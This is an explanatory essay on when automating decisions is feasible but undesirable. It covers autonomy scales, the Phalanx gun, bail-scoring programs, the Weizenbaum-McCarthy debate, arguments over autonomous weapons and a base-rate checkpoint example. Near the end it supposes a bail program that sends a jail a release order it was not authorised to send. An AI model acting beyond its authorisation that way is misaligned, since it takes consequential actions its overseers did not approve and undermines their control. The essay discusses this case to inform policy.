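# Limits on automated decision-making: when full autonomy is technically feasible but socially undesirable

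## What it means for a machine to decide without a person

Limits on automated decision-making are rules that reserve certain decisions for people, or that let a machine make them only while a person supervises. Some people defend such rules because they think machines do the task badly, and would drop the rules once machines improved. Others would keep them even if machines did the task better than any person. The disagreement arises in lending, medicine and transport, but it is clearest in decisions about whom to attack in war and how to judge a person in court.

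An automated decision is one that a machine produces about a person or an action, whether or not a person then reviews it. Many are trivial. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) gives examples of increasing seriousness, in which a program matches a restaurant to somebody's tastes, turns down a credit card application, sends a donor organ to a different patient, denies bail, or engages a target.

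In *Autonomous Systems*, a collection for NATO policymakers, Williams and Scharre start from a broad definition of an autonomous system as a machine or program that performs some task by itself once somebody has switched it on. This includes robot vacuum cleaners and the anti-lock brakes in an ordinary car.

A machine is fully autonomous when it selects and carries out a consequential action, and no person approves the action or is ready to stop it in time. If a machine refuses a loan, a bank clerk who can reverse the decision a month later may repair the damage, but has not stopped the refusal in time.

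As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Methods for keeping them within their instructions and monitoring what they do are still imperfect.

### Three meanings of "autonomy"

Engineers and philosophers use the word "autonomy" to mean different things, so people who argue about autonomous machines often misunderstand each other.

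Engineers who call a machine autonomous usually mean that it operates without supervision. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, treats this as the milder sense of the word, in which people hand over control to a machine within some domain, as they do with a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon. The machine's purpose still comes from outside it, as when a passenger chooses the station and the car finds the way there.

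A more demanding sense of autonomy requires a machine to choose its own goals. People have this sense in mind when they fear a superintelligent machine whose aims diverge from humanity's. Wheeler argues that a fully autonomous agent in this sense must arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. It would need something like a set of values, and the ability to take on new ones.

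Wheeler builds on an analysis by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who treated autonomy as a matter of degree in three respects: how far an agent's past experience has shaped its behaviour, how far the behaviour arises from within the system instead of following a designer's plan, and how far the agent can reflect on its own workings and change them. Simulated birds illustrate the second. Each bird follows a few local rules about keeping its distance and matching its neighbours' speed, and together they form a flock that steers around obstacles, although nobody programmed the flock as a whole. Wheeler thinks a machine could be highly autonomous in all three respects and still lack a life-plan of its own.

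The oldest sense of autonomy comes from moral philosophy, particularly from Immanuel Kant, for whom an autonomous being acts on reasons. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) concludes from this that a machine with this kind of autonomy would necessarily behave ethically.

For Hooker, behaviour counts as action only when it can be explained by reasons as well as by causes. A mosquito's bite has only a biological explanation. When a person holds their breath to stop the hiccups, the behaviour can also be explained by reasons: hiccups are annoying, and people say that this cures them. A machine's behaviour could qualify too. Hooker imagines a housework robot that leaves the dishes unwashed and, when its owner asks why, replies that its joints are rusting and that the mechanic advised it to avoid water. If the robot can routinely explain its behaviour in this way, the owner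 can reasonably regard it as an agent, even if the owner could also have predicted everything it did from its program.

Hooker next argues that anyone who takes a reason to justify their own action must accept that it justifies the same action for everyone in the same position. Suppose someone lies because it is convenient. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would stop being convenient. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasoning contradicts itself and so cannot explain the liar's behaviour, which means the lie was never an action in the full sense. It follows that all true actions are ethical, including all the actions of an autonomous machine.

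The last inference is doubtful. Most people would say that the liar did act, wrongly, and for a reason that is easy to understand. Even if Hooker is right, the result offers little reassurance about any machine that somebody might actually build, because it depends mostly on the definition of autonomy. A household robot that smashes the furniture whenever its owner is away does not refute the theory, since Hooker would say that it is not exercising autonomy when it does so and that the owner may lock it away. The owner still has to find out whether the robot is autonomous in Hooker's sense.

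The disputes over weapons and courts are mainly about machines operating without supervision. A landmine operates entirely without supervision, even though it has no goals or reasons.

### Levels, stages and loops

Unsupervised operation also comes in degrees. The best-known attempt to measure them began under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. An operator on the surface might steer such an arm by hand throughout, or might tell the computer to take a nut off a bolt and then watch. Between these extremes they marked out ten levels, which in the form now common run roughly as follows:

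1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
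9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks, because if the person falls asleep, a level 5 machine does nothing but a level 6 machine goes ahead. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of the action only afterwards, if at all, so these levels amount to full autonomy unless somebody can intervene another way. Level 6 also amounts to full autonomy if the person has too little time to use the veto.

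Car makers have their own scale, which comes from the engineering body SAE and is summarised in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025). Its six levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Adaptive cruise control is near the bottom. In the middle, the car steers and accelerates while the driver watches continuously. Higher up, the car does all the driving within defined conditions and hands control back to the driver when it needs help.

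A higher level of automation is not always better. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten-level scale to software that helps people explore data through charts, and found only five of the levels in use. One program, Voyager, designed the whole chart. Its successor, Voyager 2, designed only part of the chart and let users edit the rest, so they could express what they wanted to see.

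The scale has had many critics, including Sheridan. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), quotes Sheridan's remark that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a good design may offer plenty of both. Williams and Scharre add that different writers' levels rarely agree, and that a 2012 US Defense Science Board report recommended abandoning levels.

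A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine is doing. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can then set the level of automation separately for each stage. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

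Military writers more often talk about a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Williams and Scharre explain the usual terms. With a person "in the loop", the machine performs part of the task, then stops and waits for human input. With a person "on the loop", the machine runs by itself, but somebody monitors it and can intervene. With the person "out of the loop", nobody can intervene.

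A machine's level of autonomy does not show how clever it is or how much harm it can do. A landmine and a toaster both run on simple mechanical switches, with no person involved once someone has set them going, but the landmine is far more dangerous. A chess program that plays better than any human can be at level 4, suggesting moves to a player who is free to ignore them.

### A missile-defence gun and a bail decision

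The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles. The navy first installed it in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. The gun can perform all four stages automatically. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), it searches for and detects targets (gathering information), evaluates and tracks them (analysis), and engages them (choosing a target and firing). It also checks whether it has destroyed the target.

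Williams and Scharre report that at least 30 nations have deployed or are developing defensive weapons that work under human supervision. The controllers are on the loop: they watch in real time and can break off an engagement. Because they are on the same ship or base as the weapon, they can also override the hardware if the software fails. A gun under such supervision is automatic at every stage but not fully autonomous, provided that the supervisor can stop it in time. That may be hard, because militaries adopted these systems to counter attacks that come too fast for people to respond adequately. At its top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, the Phalanx would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds.

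A bail decision settles whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose a court uses a program that collects the defendant's criminal record and history of missed hearings, then scores the risk that the defendant will fail to appear or commit another offence. The judge decides after reading the score and listening to the lawyers, and court and jail staff carry out the order. The program does most of the information gathering and all of the scoring, but people make the decision and act on it.

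Now suppose the court is short of judges and adopts a rule that any defendant who scores below some threshold goes free without a hearing, and the program sends the release order to the jail. For those defendants, the choice and the action are now automatic too, and the judge has moved from in the loop to out of it. The program is no more intelligent than before and produces the same scores, and the process is unchanged for defendants above the threshold.

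Automation can also be limited to the last stage, carrying out a decision that a person has made. A fighter pilot who decides to attack a particular aircraft, for example, may fire a missile that steers itself to the target. Calling a system "fully autonomous" is therefore not very informative without specifying the stage and the task.

### Weapons and courts

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the United Nations' expert on extrajudicial killings have all used the term in broadly this sense, as Williams and Scharre note. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones, whose crews choose each target, and pilots' homing missiles. It includes the Phalanx, whose current version can engage helicopters and small boats as well as missiles, and the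 Israeli Harpy, a flying munition that searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds a match. Israel has sold the Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, China and India. Such weapons are not new, although militaries have so far used the supervised defensive ones narrowly, to protect bases and vehicles with people in them.

In the international debate, a "fully autonomous" weapon usually means one that selects and engages targets without any human supervision or control. Umbrello (2021), in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, objects that this definition leaves out how armed forces plan operations and how engineers design weapons. People decide where to launch a Harpy and specify which radars it should look for. Calls for "meaningful human control", the requirement that people govern the use of force and answer for it, raise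 the question of whether that kind of control is enough.

A judge's work is harder to describe as a single task, and software might take over only some parts of it. Judges find facts, for instance by working out which witness to believe and whether the defendant took the bicycle. They apply rules, for instance by deciding whether someone who took a bicycle and meant to return it has committed theft. They also use discretion where the law leaves a range, as it often does in sentencing, and weigh the defendant's circumstances. A speed camera linked to a schedule of fixed fines already does simple versions of the first two jobs and needs no discretion.

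Judges also give reasons, which the losing side can read and challenge on appeal. The parties come to court partly for this explanation. The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues don't include explanation, because a missile-defence gun or an autopilot can finish its task without one.

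## Why being able to automate a decision does not settle whether to

A court that could hand its bail decisions to a program would still have to decide whether to do so. Automating a task is technically feasible if the machine can do it reliably enough under real conditions and stay within its instructions. It is socially desirable if the society has good reason, all things considered, to let a machine do the task. People confuse the two when they take the fact that a machine works as permission to use it, or when their dislike of the idea of a machine judge leads them to believe that nobody could build a good one.

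In 1976, two computer scientists argued over whether being able to automate a decision is reason enough to do it. Their disagreement is still a useful introduction to the subject because neither based his argument on what computers could do at the time.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum taught at MIT, where in the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a short program that held typed conversations and in its best-known role imitated a psychotherapist. In a review of Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the geneticist Lederberg (1976) reports that Weizenbaum wrote it because people had responded to one of his programs as if it were an empathic companion. Weizenbaum also had older reasons to distrust people who prided themselves on being rational. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum fled Nazi Germany with his parents at 13, and later described what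 he had seen there as "the miscarriage of the ultimate form of rationality".

*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the central passage of Weizenbaum's book. Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, much as they can flip coins in very sophisticated ways, but holds that people ought not to give them such tasks. He accepted that a computer might sometimes decide correctly, but wrote that it would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

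Weizenbaum objected even to the idea that people could tell a computer what a judge knows. John McCarthy, who worked at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, disagreed and wrote a hostile review. Weizenbaum answered the review point by point in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). The two men agreed that computers should not do a task that nobody should do. But people should sometimes practise psychotherapy, and McCarthy saw no objection to a machine doing it if it cured people.

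Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms the patient and perhaps the surgeon as well. He feared that patients of a machine therapist would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this image of what a human being is would do the culture too much harm. He had seen something similar in surgeons, who may come to see everyone, including themselves, as objects after years of cutting and sewing.

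He also denied having claimed that computers could not reason as powerfully as people. He had written that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. He argued instead that a computer gets its knowledge from a different experience of the world, so its intelligence must always be "alien" over a certain range of human affairs.

McCarthy replied within two days in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He argued that lobotomy doesn't cure people at all if it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He did not support using any existing program as a therapist, and he thought it was premature to work on one until people understood mental processes better. For a future program, he envisioned the usual medical precautions, including tests of whether the treatment works and what side effects it has. He also asked for a definition of "obscenity", Weizenbaum's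 word for some of this research, and asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not committing it.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both thought a treatment that relieves the symptoms but damages the person is bad. McCarthy assumed that medical trials would detect the damage, but Weizenbaum was thinking of a change in how patients, and eventually everybody else, think about themselves, which an ordinary trial of a therapy might well miss.

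### What is wrong with a correct decision?

Weizenbaum never set out his argument in one place. Sarasin (2022), who reread the book more than forty years after its German edition, found it sweeping and contradictory. But the central passage and the reply to McCarthy together give something like this:

1. A computer learns about the world through experience unlike a human being's.
2. So its grasp of some human affairs will always be alien, however intelligent it becomes.
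3. Judging a defendant and treating a psychiatric patient are among those affairs.
4. Nobody should accept such a decision when it rests on an alien grasp of the person, even if it is correct.
5. So people should not give these decisions to computers.

McCarthy attacked the step from 1 to 2 by pointing out that people who are deaf and blind experience the world very differently from other people but still arrive at surprisingly similar views of it. This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because a deaf and blind child still has a human body and grows up among people, whether or not they love the child. Lederberg disliked much of the book but found this part persuasive, because he thought that compassion and judgment draw on a lifetime of being human. Today's language models complicate the matter because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. A model has been trained on many descriptions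 of grief, though it has never lost anyone. It isn't obvious how alien this makes the model, or that it is always more removed from a defendant's life than a judge who grew up rich.

Step 3 covers too much. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Buchanan, another Stanford computer scientist, traced the whole argument to the principle that it is wrong to treat anyone as less than a whole person. But he pointed out that people sometimes want to be treated that way, as when they vote and their ballots are counted without regard to who they are. A driver with a speeding fine may want the same. Weizenbaum told Buchanan in a message that September (Weizenbaum, 1976) that the review was deep enough to deserve a careful answer, but that he would not find the time to write one.

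Most of the weight falls on step 4. The word "alien" can be taken there as a prediction or as a reason.

Weizenbaum meant his objection to cover correct decisions as well as wrong ones. A program has no experience of bereavement, so it may misread a widow's silence and recommend the wrong treatment. That is a sensible worry, and somebody can test it by comparing the program's recommendations with what happens to patients. His objection would still apply if the test showed that the worry was unfounded.

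Anyone who objects to automated decisions because the machine's reasoning is alien needs to show that this counts against even a correct decision. Suppose a judge convicts by tossing a coin, and the defendant happens to be guilty. The verdict is correct, but the defendant still has a complaint, part of which is that the coin will get other cases wrong. To remove that part, imagine a device that is never wrong about guilt, although nobody can work out how it does it. Plenty of people would still object to jailing someone on the basis of its output. Others would reply that a device that is never wrong must be responding to the facts of the case somehow, and that a defendant can't ask for more.

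Whether a machine should judge a defendant depends on whether a court owes the defendant something besides the right verdict, such as reasons the defendant can contest. Calling the machine alien does not answer that. If a court does owe such reasons, an inscrutable human judge also fails the defendant, and a machine that supplied good reasons might not. Weizenbaum's conclusion needs a further premise about what people owe each other, which he mostly took for granted. His book's distinction between deciding and choosing doesn't supply that premise. Just Tech's short summary of the book describes deciding as something people can program and choosing as the product of judgment, with room for emotion, but this doesn't explain why a verdict has to be a choice.

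There is a good reason to put "correct" in quotation marks, as Weizenbaum did. A machine can be right about whether the defendant took the bicycle. But where the law allows a range of sentences, there may be no single right one, and a sentence may be acceptable partly because someone with the authority to do so weighed the case.

The passage ends with a different argument. Weizenbaum wrote that because "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", people should not now give computers tasks that demand wisdom. This argument would no longer apply once somebody built a wise computer. But a few lines earlier, he had said the fault was there "always and necessarily", a claim that would hold whatever advances computing made. McCarthy complained that many of the book's assertions came with counter-assertions attached, and his complaint fits this passage.

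### Sorting objections by what survives

Objections to automation can be performance-based or principled. A performance-based objection no longer applies once the machine does the task well enough, while a principled one would apply even if the machine did the task better than any person. We can tell which kind someone is making by asking what would remain of their objection in that case.

One objection to automating decisions is that machines make mistakes, for instance that an autonomous weapon will mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle. But if the weapon does this less often than the most careful soldier, wanting fewer mistakes is a reason to prefer the weapon.

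Most complaints about bias are not reasons to prefer human judgment when a program is less biased than the people it would replace. For example, if a bail program treats defendants of different races more evenly than the fairest judge does, its remaining bias is no argument for giving the decision back to judges. But a critic may still have grounds to object to jailing anyone on the basis of a risk score, however accurate, because the score comes from what other, similar people did.

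The objection that machines cannot explain their decisions depends on what counts as part of the task. Explaining is part of a judge's job, so a machine that outperformed the best judge would have to explain better too, and the objection would no longer apply. Buchanan treated explanation as an engineering problem and thought a program was less dangerous if it could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. Someone who still objects to such a program probably doubts that its explanation reflects how it actually reached the decision.

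Improving a machine's performance makes the problem of responsibility rarer but does not solve it. In a 1972 passage that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum warned that when no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it. If a machine errs once in a million cases, the person affected by that error still has nobody to hold to account. A law that made a person answerable might solve the problem without any change to the machine.

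Some people hold that no machine should decide to kill or imprison a human being, however well it chooses. Improving the machine's choices would not answer this objection, but only because its defenders have defined it to apply however good those choices are. They still have to explain what makes it wrong for a machine to decide.

Principled objections can depend on facts. Weizenbaum's worry about therapy is principled, since a more effective program would not remove it. But the worry would be much weaker if researchers followed patients treated by a program for years and found that they thought of themselves just as other patients do.

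Other objections get stronger as the machine improves. Speech recognition, for example, becomes more useful for eavesdropping as it becomes more accurate. Weizenbaum expected governments to use it that way. Lederberg agreed that it might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, although it might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words.

One organisation can hold both kinds of objection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused two military uses of them, citing reliability for one and rights for the other.

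### Why a limit may need a review date

A legislature that bans automated bail decisions because the programs make too many errors should say how few errors it would accept and set a date to check whether programs meet that standard. Otherwise the ban may outlast its reason and keep defendants in jail whom a better program would have released. If the legislature bans them because it thinks defendants are entitled to a human decision, the law needs no review date, since a more accurate program wouldn't affect that reason. If a ban rests on a social fact, such as how machine therapy affects patients' self-image, the legislature should occasionally recheck that fact, not the program's performance.

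People often give the wrong kind of reason for opposing automation. A campaigner who objects on principle may lead with error rates because they are easier to argue about than dignity, and then have no argument ready when the errors fall. Weizenbaum sometimes declined to give a reason. When biologists proposed a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, he asked why anyone should have to explain a refusal to treat life as an object. Buchanan thought refusing to give reasons was as mad as what Weizenbaum opposed, because the public and its legislators cannot make informed decisions if scientists won't give them reasons.

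People have often been wrong about what machines will never do and about what they will soon do. Lederberg recalled that researchers in the early 1950s had wrongly promised high-quality translation and master-level chess "within the visible future". He also read Weizenbaum as predicting that machines would never match human creative imagination to any significant degree, and as denying that speech recognition was feasible. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum protested that he had warned against concluding from present ignorance that something is impossible. The warning was sound, since ordinary phones now turn speech into text, and the chess programs that the early researchers promised arrived, decades late. A legislature that had treated either task as permanently beyond machines would have been wrong.

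A capable system can still be unreliable. Methods for keeping AI models within their instructions are still imperfect, so a bail program might score defendants very accurately but occasionally send the jail a release order it was not authorised to send. Automating bail with that program would not be technically feasible in the sense that matters here, and a review that checked only the accuracy of its scores would miss the fault.

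### "It will happen anyway"

People often reply to proposed limits by saying that automation is coming whatever anyone thinks of it. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Weizenbaum was already tired of a related argument. He describes the typical essay on the social impact of computers, which opens with all the good they have done and often tries to show that the social order would have collapsed without them.

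Even if automation will happen anyway, it does not follow that people should give up on limiting it. That would follow only if limits made no difference to how much automation happens, when it happens, or under what conditions. People lock their doors and prosecute burglars even though some burglary will happen anyway.

Choosing not to automate can make a difference in the courts. A private company may build a program that scores defendants, but only the state can give that program the power to release anyone from jail, and no court gains an advantage over another by automating first.

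The argument is stronger in war, where an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. McCarthy made a version of it in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), ten years after their first exchange, when the subject was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to build defences against nuclear missiles. He thought this work made nuclear war less likely, and that the risk would rise if Weizenbaum persuaded others. Whether or not he was right about missile defence, one side's restraint can leave everybody worse off. That is a serious argument against one side limiting itself alone, and also an argument for limits that bind both sides, if anyone can negotiate and verify them.

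### What it costs to leave decisions with people

The opposite mistake is to assume that banning automation has no drawbacks. Buchanan noticed that Weizenbaum's position, taken to an extreme, would mean ranking the worst human decision-maker above the best program anyone will ever write.

Not all human judges are good, and it can be hard to tell which ones are. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges*, D'Amato asks whether the law can dictate a result when the judge personally favors a different one, and how anyone would know. He describes judges as "preeminently capable of rationalizing their results". If so, some defendants are already judged on grounds that no one should be willing to accept, in opinions that seem well reasoned.

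Supposing that a machine outperforms the best judge helps sort objections to automation, because any objection that remains must be one of principle. But the best judge is the wrong benchmark for making policy. A legislature has to compare the machine it can get with the judges it has, some of whom are tired and have only a few minutes for each case.

Weizenbaum asked his readers to consider what they lose by committing to a technology. The same question applies to going without it. Someone who would forbid a more accurate bail program on principle may be right, but should be able to say roughly how many people who would have turned up for trial they would accept keeping in jail to uphold that principle, and for how many extra weeks.

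## Whether machines would decide better

If a machine makes fewer grave errors than the people who now do a job, a rule that keeps the machine out has victims. They include civilians whom frightened soldiers shoot, and defendants who wait in jail because a judge wrongly expected them to run. The strongest case for autonomy starts from these people:

1. The machine would make fewer grave errors than the people it replaces.
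2. Each of those errors costs somebody their life or liberty.
3. Nothing else about using the machine does enough harm to cancel the gain.
4. So restricting the machine costs lives and liberty on balance.

Step 1 is a factual claim, with better public evidence from courts than from war. Hardly anyone disputes step 2. Step 3 is the hardest to check, because some of the harm automation might cause never appears in a count of errors. Someone with a principled objection can accept all four steps and still favour the restriction.

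### Robots that need not be afraid

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, is the best-known advocate of applying this argument to weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects robots to behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

Arkin's first reason is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may have to guess immediately, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait and see what the man takes out, because if it is a grenade, the army loses only equipment. Robots also need not feel fear or anger, can carry better sensors, and can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this helps explain why the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.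 Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some soldiers from committing them.

Arkin supports this with a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

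These numbers are bad, but they describe soldiers and don't show how a robot would do. They also mostly concern deliberate abuse, in which the soldier usually knows the victim is a civilian. A robot with no anger wouldn't commit such abuse unless somebody programmed it to, but it might still kill more people by mistaking them for fighters. Arkin listed telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation when he wrote *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, in which he supported a moratorium on such weapons until they met international standards. He thought there might be a moral duty to use them once they outperformed soldiers.

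The philosopher Vincent Müller argues in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016) that such robots would make wars less bad because they do not rape, can wait to be fired on before shooting, and record data that would make war criminals easier to catch. He expects fewer deaths and injuries among both fighters and civilians. He counts the robots' limited common sense as a drawback, since it will lead them to make errors and carry out unlawful orders.

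*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, proposes a lower standard than Arkin does. It holds that a state must use autonomous weapons once they obey the laws of war as well as the average remotely piloted drone does. Weapons that only matched the drones would not benefit civilians, but fewer soldiers would suffer the psychological harm of killing or carry the guilt for it.

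### Telling fighters from civilians

Critics think machines can't meet two requirements of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacking even those targets when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) explains in *Robots and respect* how much distinction involves. A weapon hunting armed men from a moving aircraft has to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, even in bad light. Recognising weapons perfectly would still not be enough, because men in many war zones carry guns as a matter of honour, and a tank may be in a playground for children to climb on. A soldier unconscious from his wounds is not a lawful target either, but to a sensor he may look just like a soldier lying in ambush.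 Human Rights Watch (2016), which campaigns for a ban, adds that people judge one another's intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language.

Part of this reply is out of date. Sparrow thought that several of these judgments would require a machine with human-level general intelligence, and he wrote when computers struggled to recognise objects in a cluttered scene. A current AI model can look at a photograph of a tank with children on it and explain why nobody should fire at it. That doesn't show that a weapon could do the same through smoke, on a computer small enough to fly, against an enemy trying to fool it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any weapon can, because states keep most of this development secret, as Bareis and Bächle note in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*. An army would have reasons not to publish its results whether they were excellent or terrible.

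Proportionality is harder because it requires weighing things that have no common unit. Sparrow writes that the number of civilian deaths an attack may risk depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether the army could achieve it some other way, whether another chance will come, and which weapons are available. The legal test is whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack. Human Rights Watch thinks this requires ethical judgment, and doubts that anyone can program such judgment.

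Major Kathleen McKendrick of the British Army, who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, grants in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* that an unpredictable machine might one day produce better outcomes than human decisions. But she argues that a machine has no moral agency and so cannot assess proportionality at all, which means existing law already rules out such weapons. Her objection would hold however good the outcomes were, so it is about principle rather than performance.

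Müller answers that the machine doesn't have to make this judgment, because a commander can make it beforehand by choosing where and when the weapon may fire. If the commander has good reason to think that only the enemy's navy is in an area of ocean, a weapon released there can attack whatever ships it finds. Human Rights Watch objects that legality depends on conditions at the moment of the attack, and by then the commander is no longer deciding anything. For example, a hospital ship might have entered the area an hour after the launch.

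Which of them is right depends on how much can change between launch and strike. Little changes in the few seconds a missile-defence gun needs, but a great deal may change while a munition circles over a town for an afternoon. Sparrow makes a similar distinction. He thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical in cities or against infantry for the foreseeable future. He thinks they might prove more reliable than people against submarines, aircraft or tanks in a marked-off area, although recognising an enemy who has surrendered or is too badly damaged to fight would be difficult.

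Human Rights Watch does not trust armies to stay within such limits. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that armies could fire them lawfully at targets in an empty desert, but armies fired them into populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. That is a fair warning about flying weapons, which an army can send anywhere. It applies less to a ship-mounted gun like the Phalanx, which navies have kept to its narrow job for over forty years.

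### Ten thousand people at a checkpoint

Even a very accurate machine can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the people it is meant to find are rare.

Suppose 10,000 people pass through a checkpoint and 20 of them are fighters. A classifier, a program that labels each person as a fighter or a civilian, correctly labels 99% of the fighters and 99% of the civilians. On average, it flags 19.8 of the 20 fighters, but it also wrongly flags 99.8 of the 9,980 civilians.

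| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the checkpoint | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |
| Flagged as fighters | about 20 | about 100 | about 120 |

Five of every six people the program flags are civilians. A weapon that was 99% accurate and fired at everyone it flagged would kill about 100 civilians along with 20 fighters. For civilians to make up just a tenth of those flagged, the program could wrongly flag only about two of the 9,980 civilians, an error rate of roughly 1 in 4,500.

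A soldier who was right 99% of the time about each group would suspect just as many civilians as the classifier. But soldiers at a checkpoint normally ask suspects for papers or search their bags rather than shooting them all. If this second check is also 99% accurate, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it clears about 99 of the 100 civilians and still catches nearly all the fighters. Running the same software on the same picture a second time would clear hardly anybody. So the classifier could be very useful for deciding whom to search, but using it to decide whom to shoot would be monstrous.

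A classifier with the same accuracy might instead run on a warship's missile-defence radar. If 990 of every 1,000 fast objects heading for the ship during a war are missiles, the program fires at about 980 of them and lets about ten through. Only about one in 10,000 of its shots is at a harmless object. The captain would worry much more about the missed missiles than about those shots.

The radar's program is no better than the one at the checkpoint, but it gets better results because a person lets it fire only when nearly everything it detects is hostile. As Müller describes the procedure, the commander sets the Phalanx to "weapons free" only when it is nearly certain that fast, missile-like objects are enemy ones. In waters that airliners fly over every day, the commander could not be so certain, and the same gun and software would be more dangerous. A single accuracy figure for an autonomous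 weapon is therefore a poor guide to how many civilians it would kill.

### Better than whom?

Sparrow thinks Arkin compares robots with the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that the standard for sparing civilians is perfection, which is reasonable to expect of people even though they seldom achieve it. Sending a machine that will foreseeably fall short is defensible only for someone who cares only about the number of dead civilians.

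Preferring fewer deaths is a fairly ordinary position, though. An army that sends frightened nineteen-year-olds into a city also knows that some of them will shoot the wrong people, so if foreseeable error is enough to condemn the machine, it seems to condemn the infantry too. The argument for autonomy also doesn't have to rest on counting deaths. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend these weapons by considering whether their use distributes the risks of war fairly.

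Another problem with Arkin's comparison is that it leaves out the weapons human soldiers use. In the journal Ethik und Militär, Wood argues that we should compare people using conventional weapons with people using autonomous ones, for a particular task. This comparison could favour either side. The alternative to a munition that searches for a particular radar may be an artillery barrage that kills everyone near the radar, or a patrol that would have noticed the family living next door.

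What armies want from the technology also matters. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) told a Red Cross conference that it is technically possible to build weapons that obey the law better than people do, and that her concern was the lack of investment in them. She said that some of the most shocking harm to civilians in current wars came from operations that people had planned meticulously, with AI that did exactly what they asked. More accurate machines would not have prevented that harm.

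### Which defendants come back

Because courts keep records, researchers have been able to compare programs with judges on real cases. The best-known comparison used technology that is now outdated, but its method still matters.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied more than 750,000 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a program to predict this risk from the charge and the defendant's record and age, but not race. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

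In a simulation, the program could cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people before trial as the judges did. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

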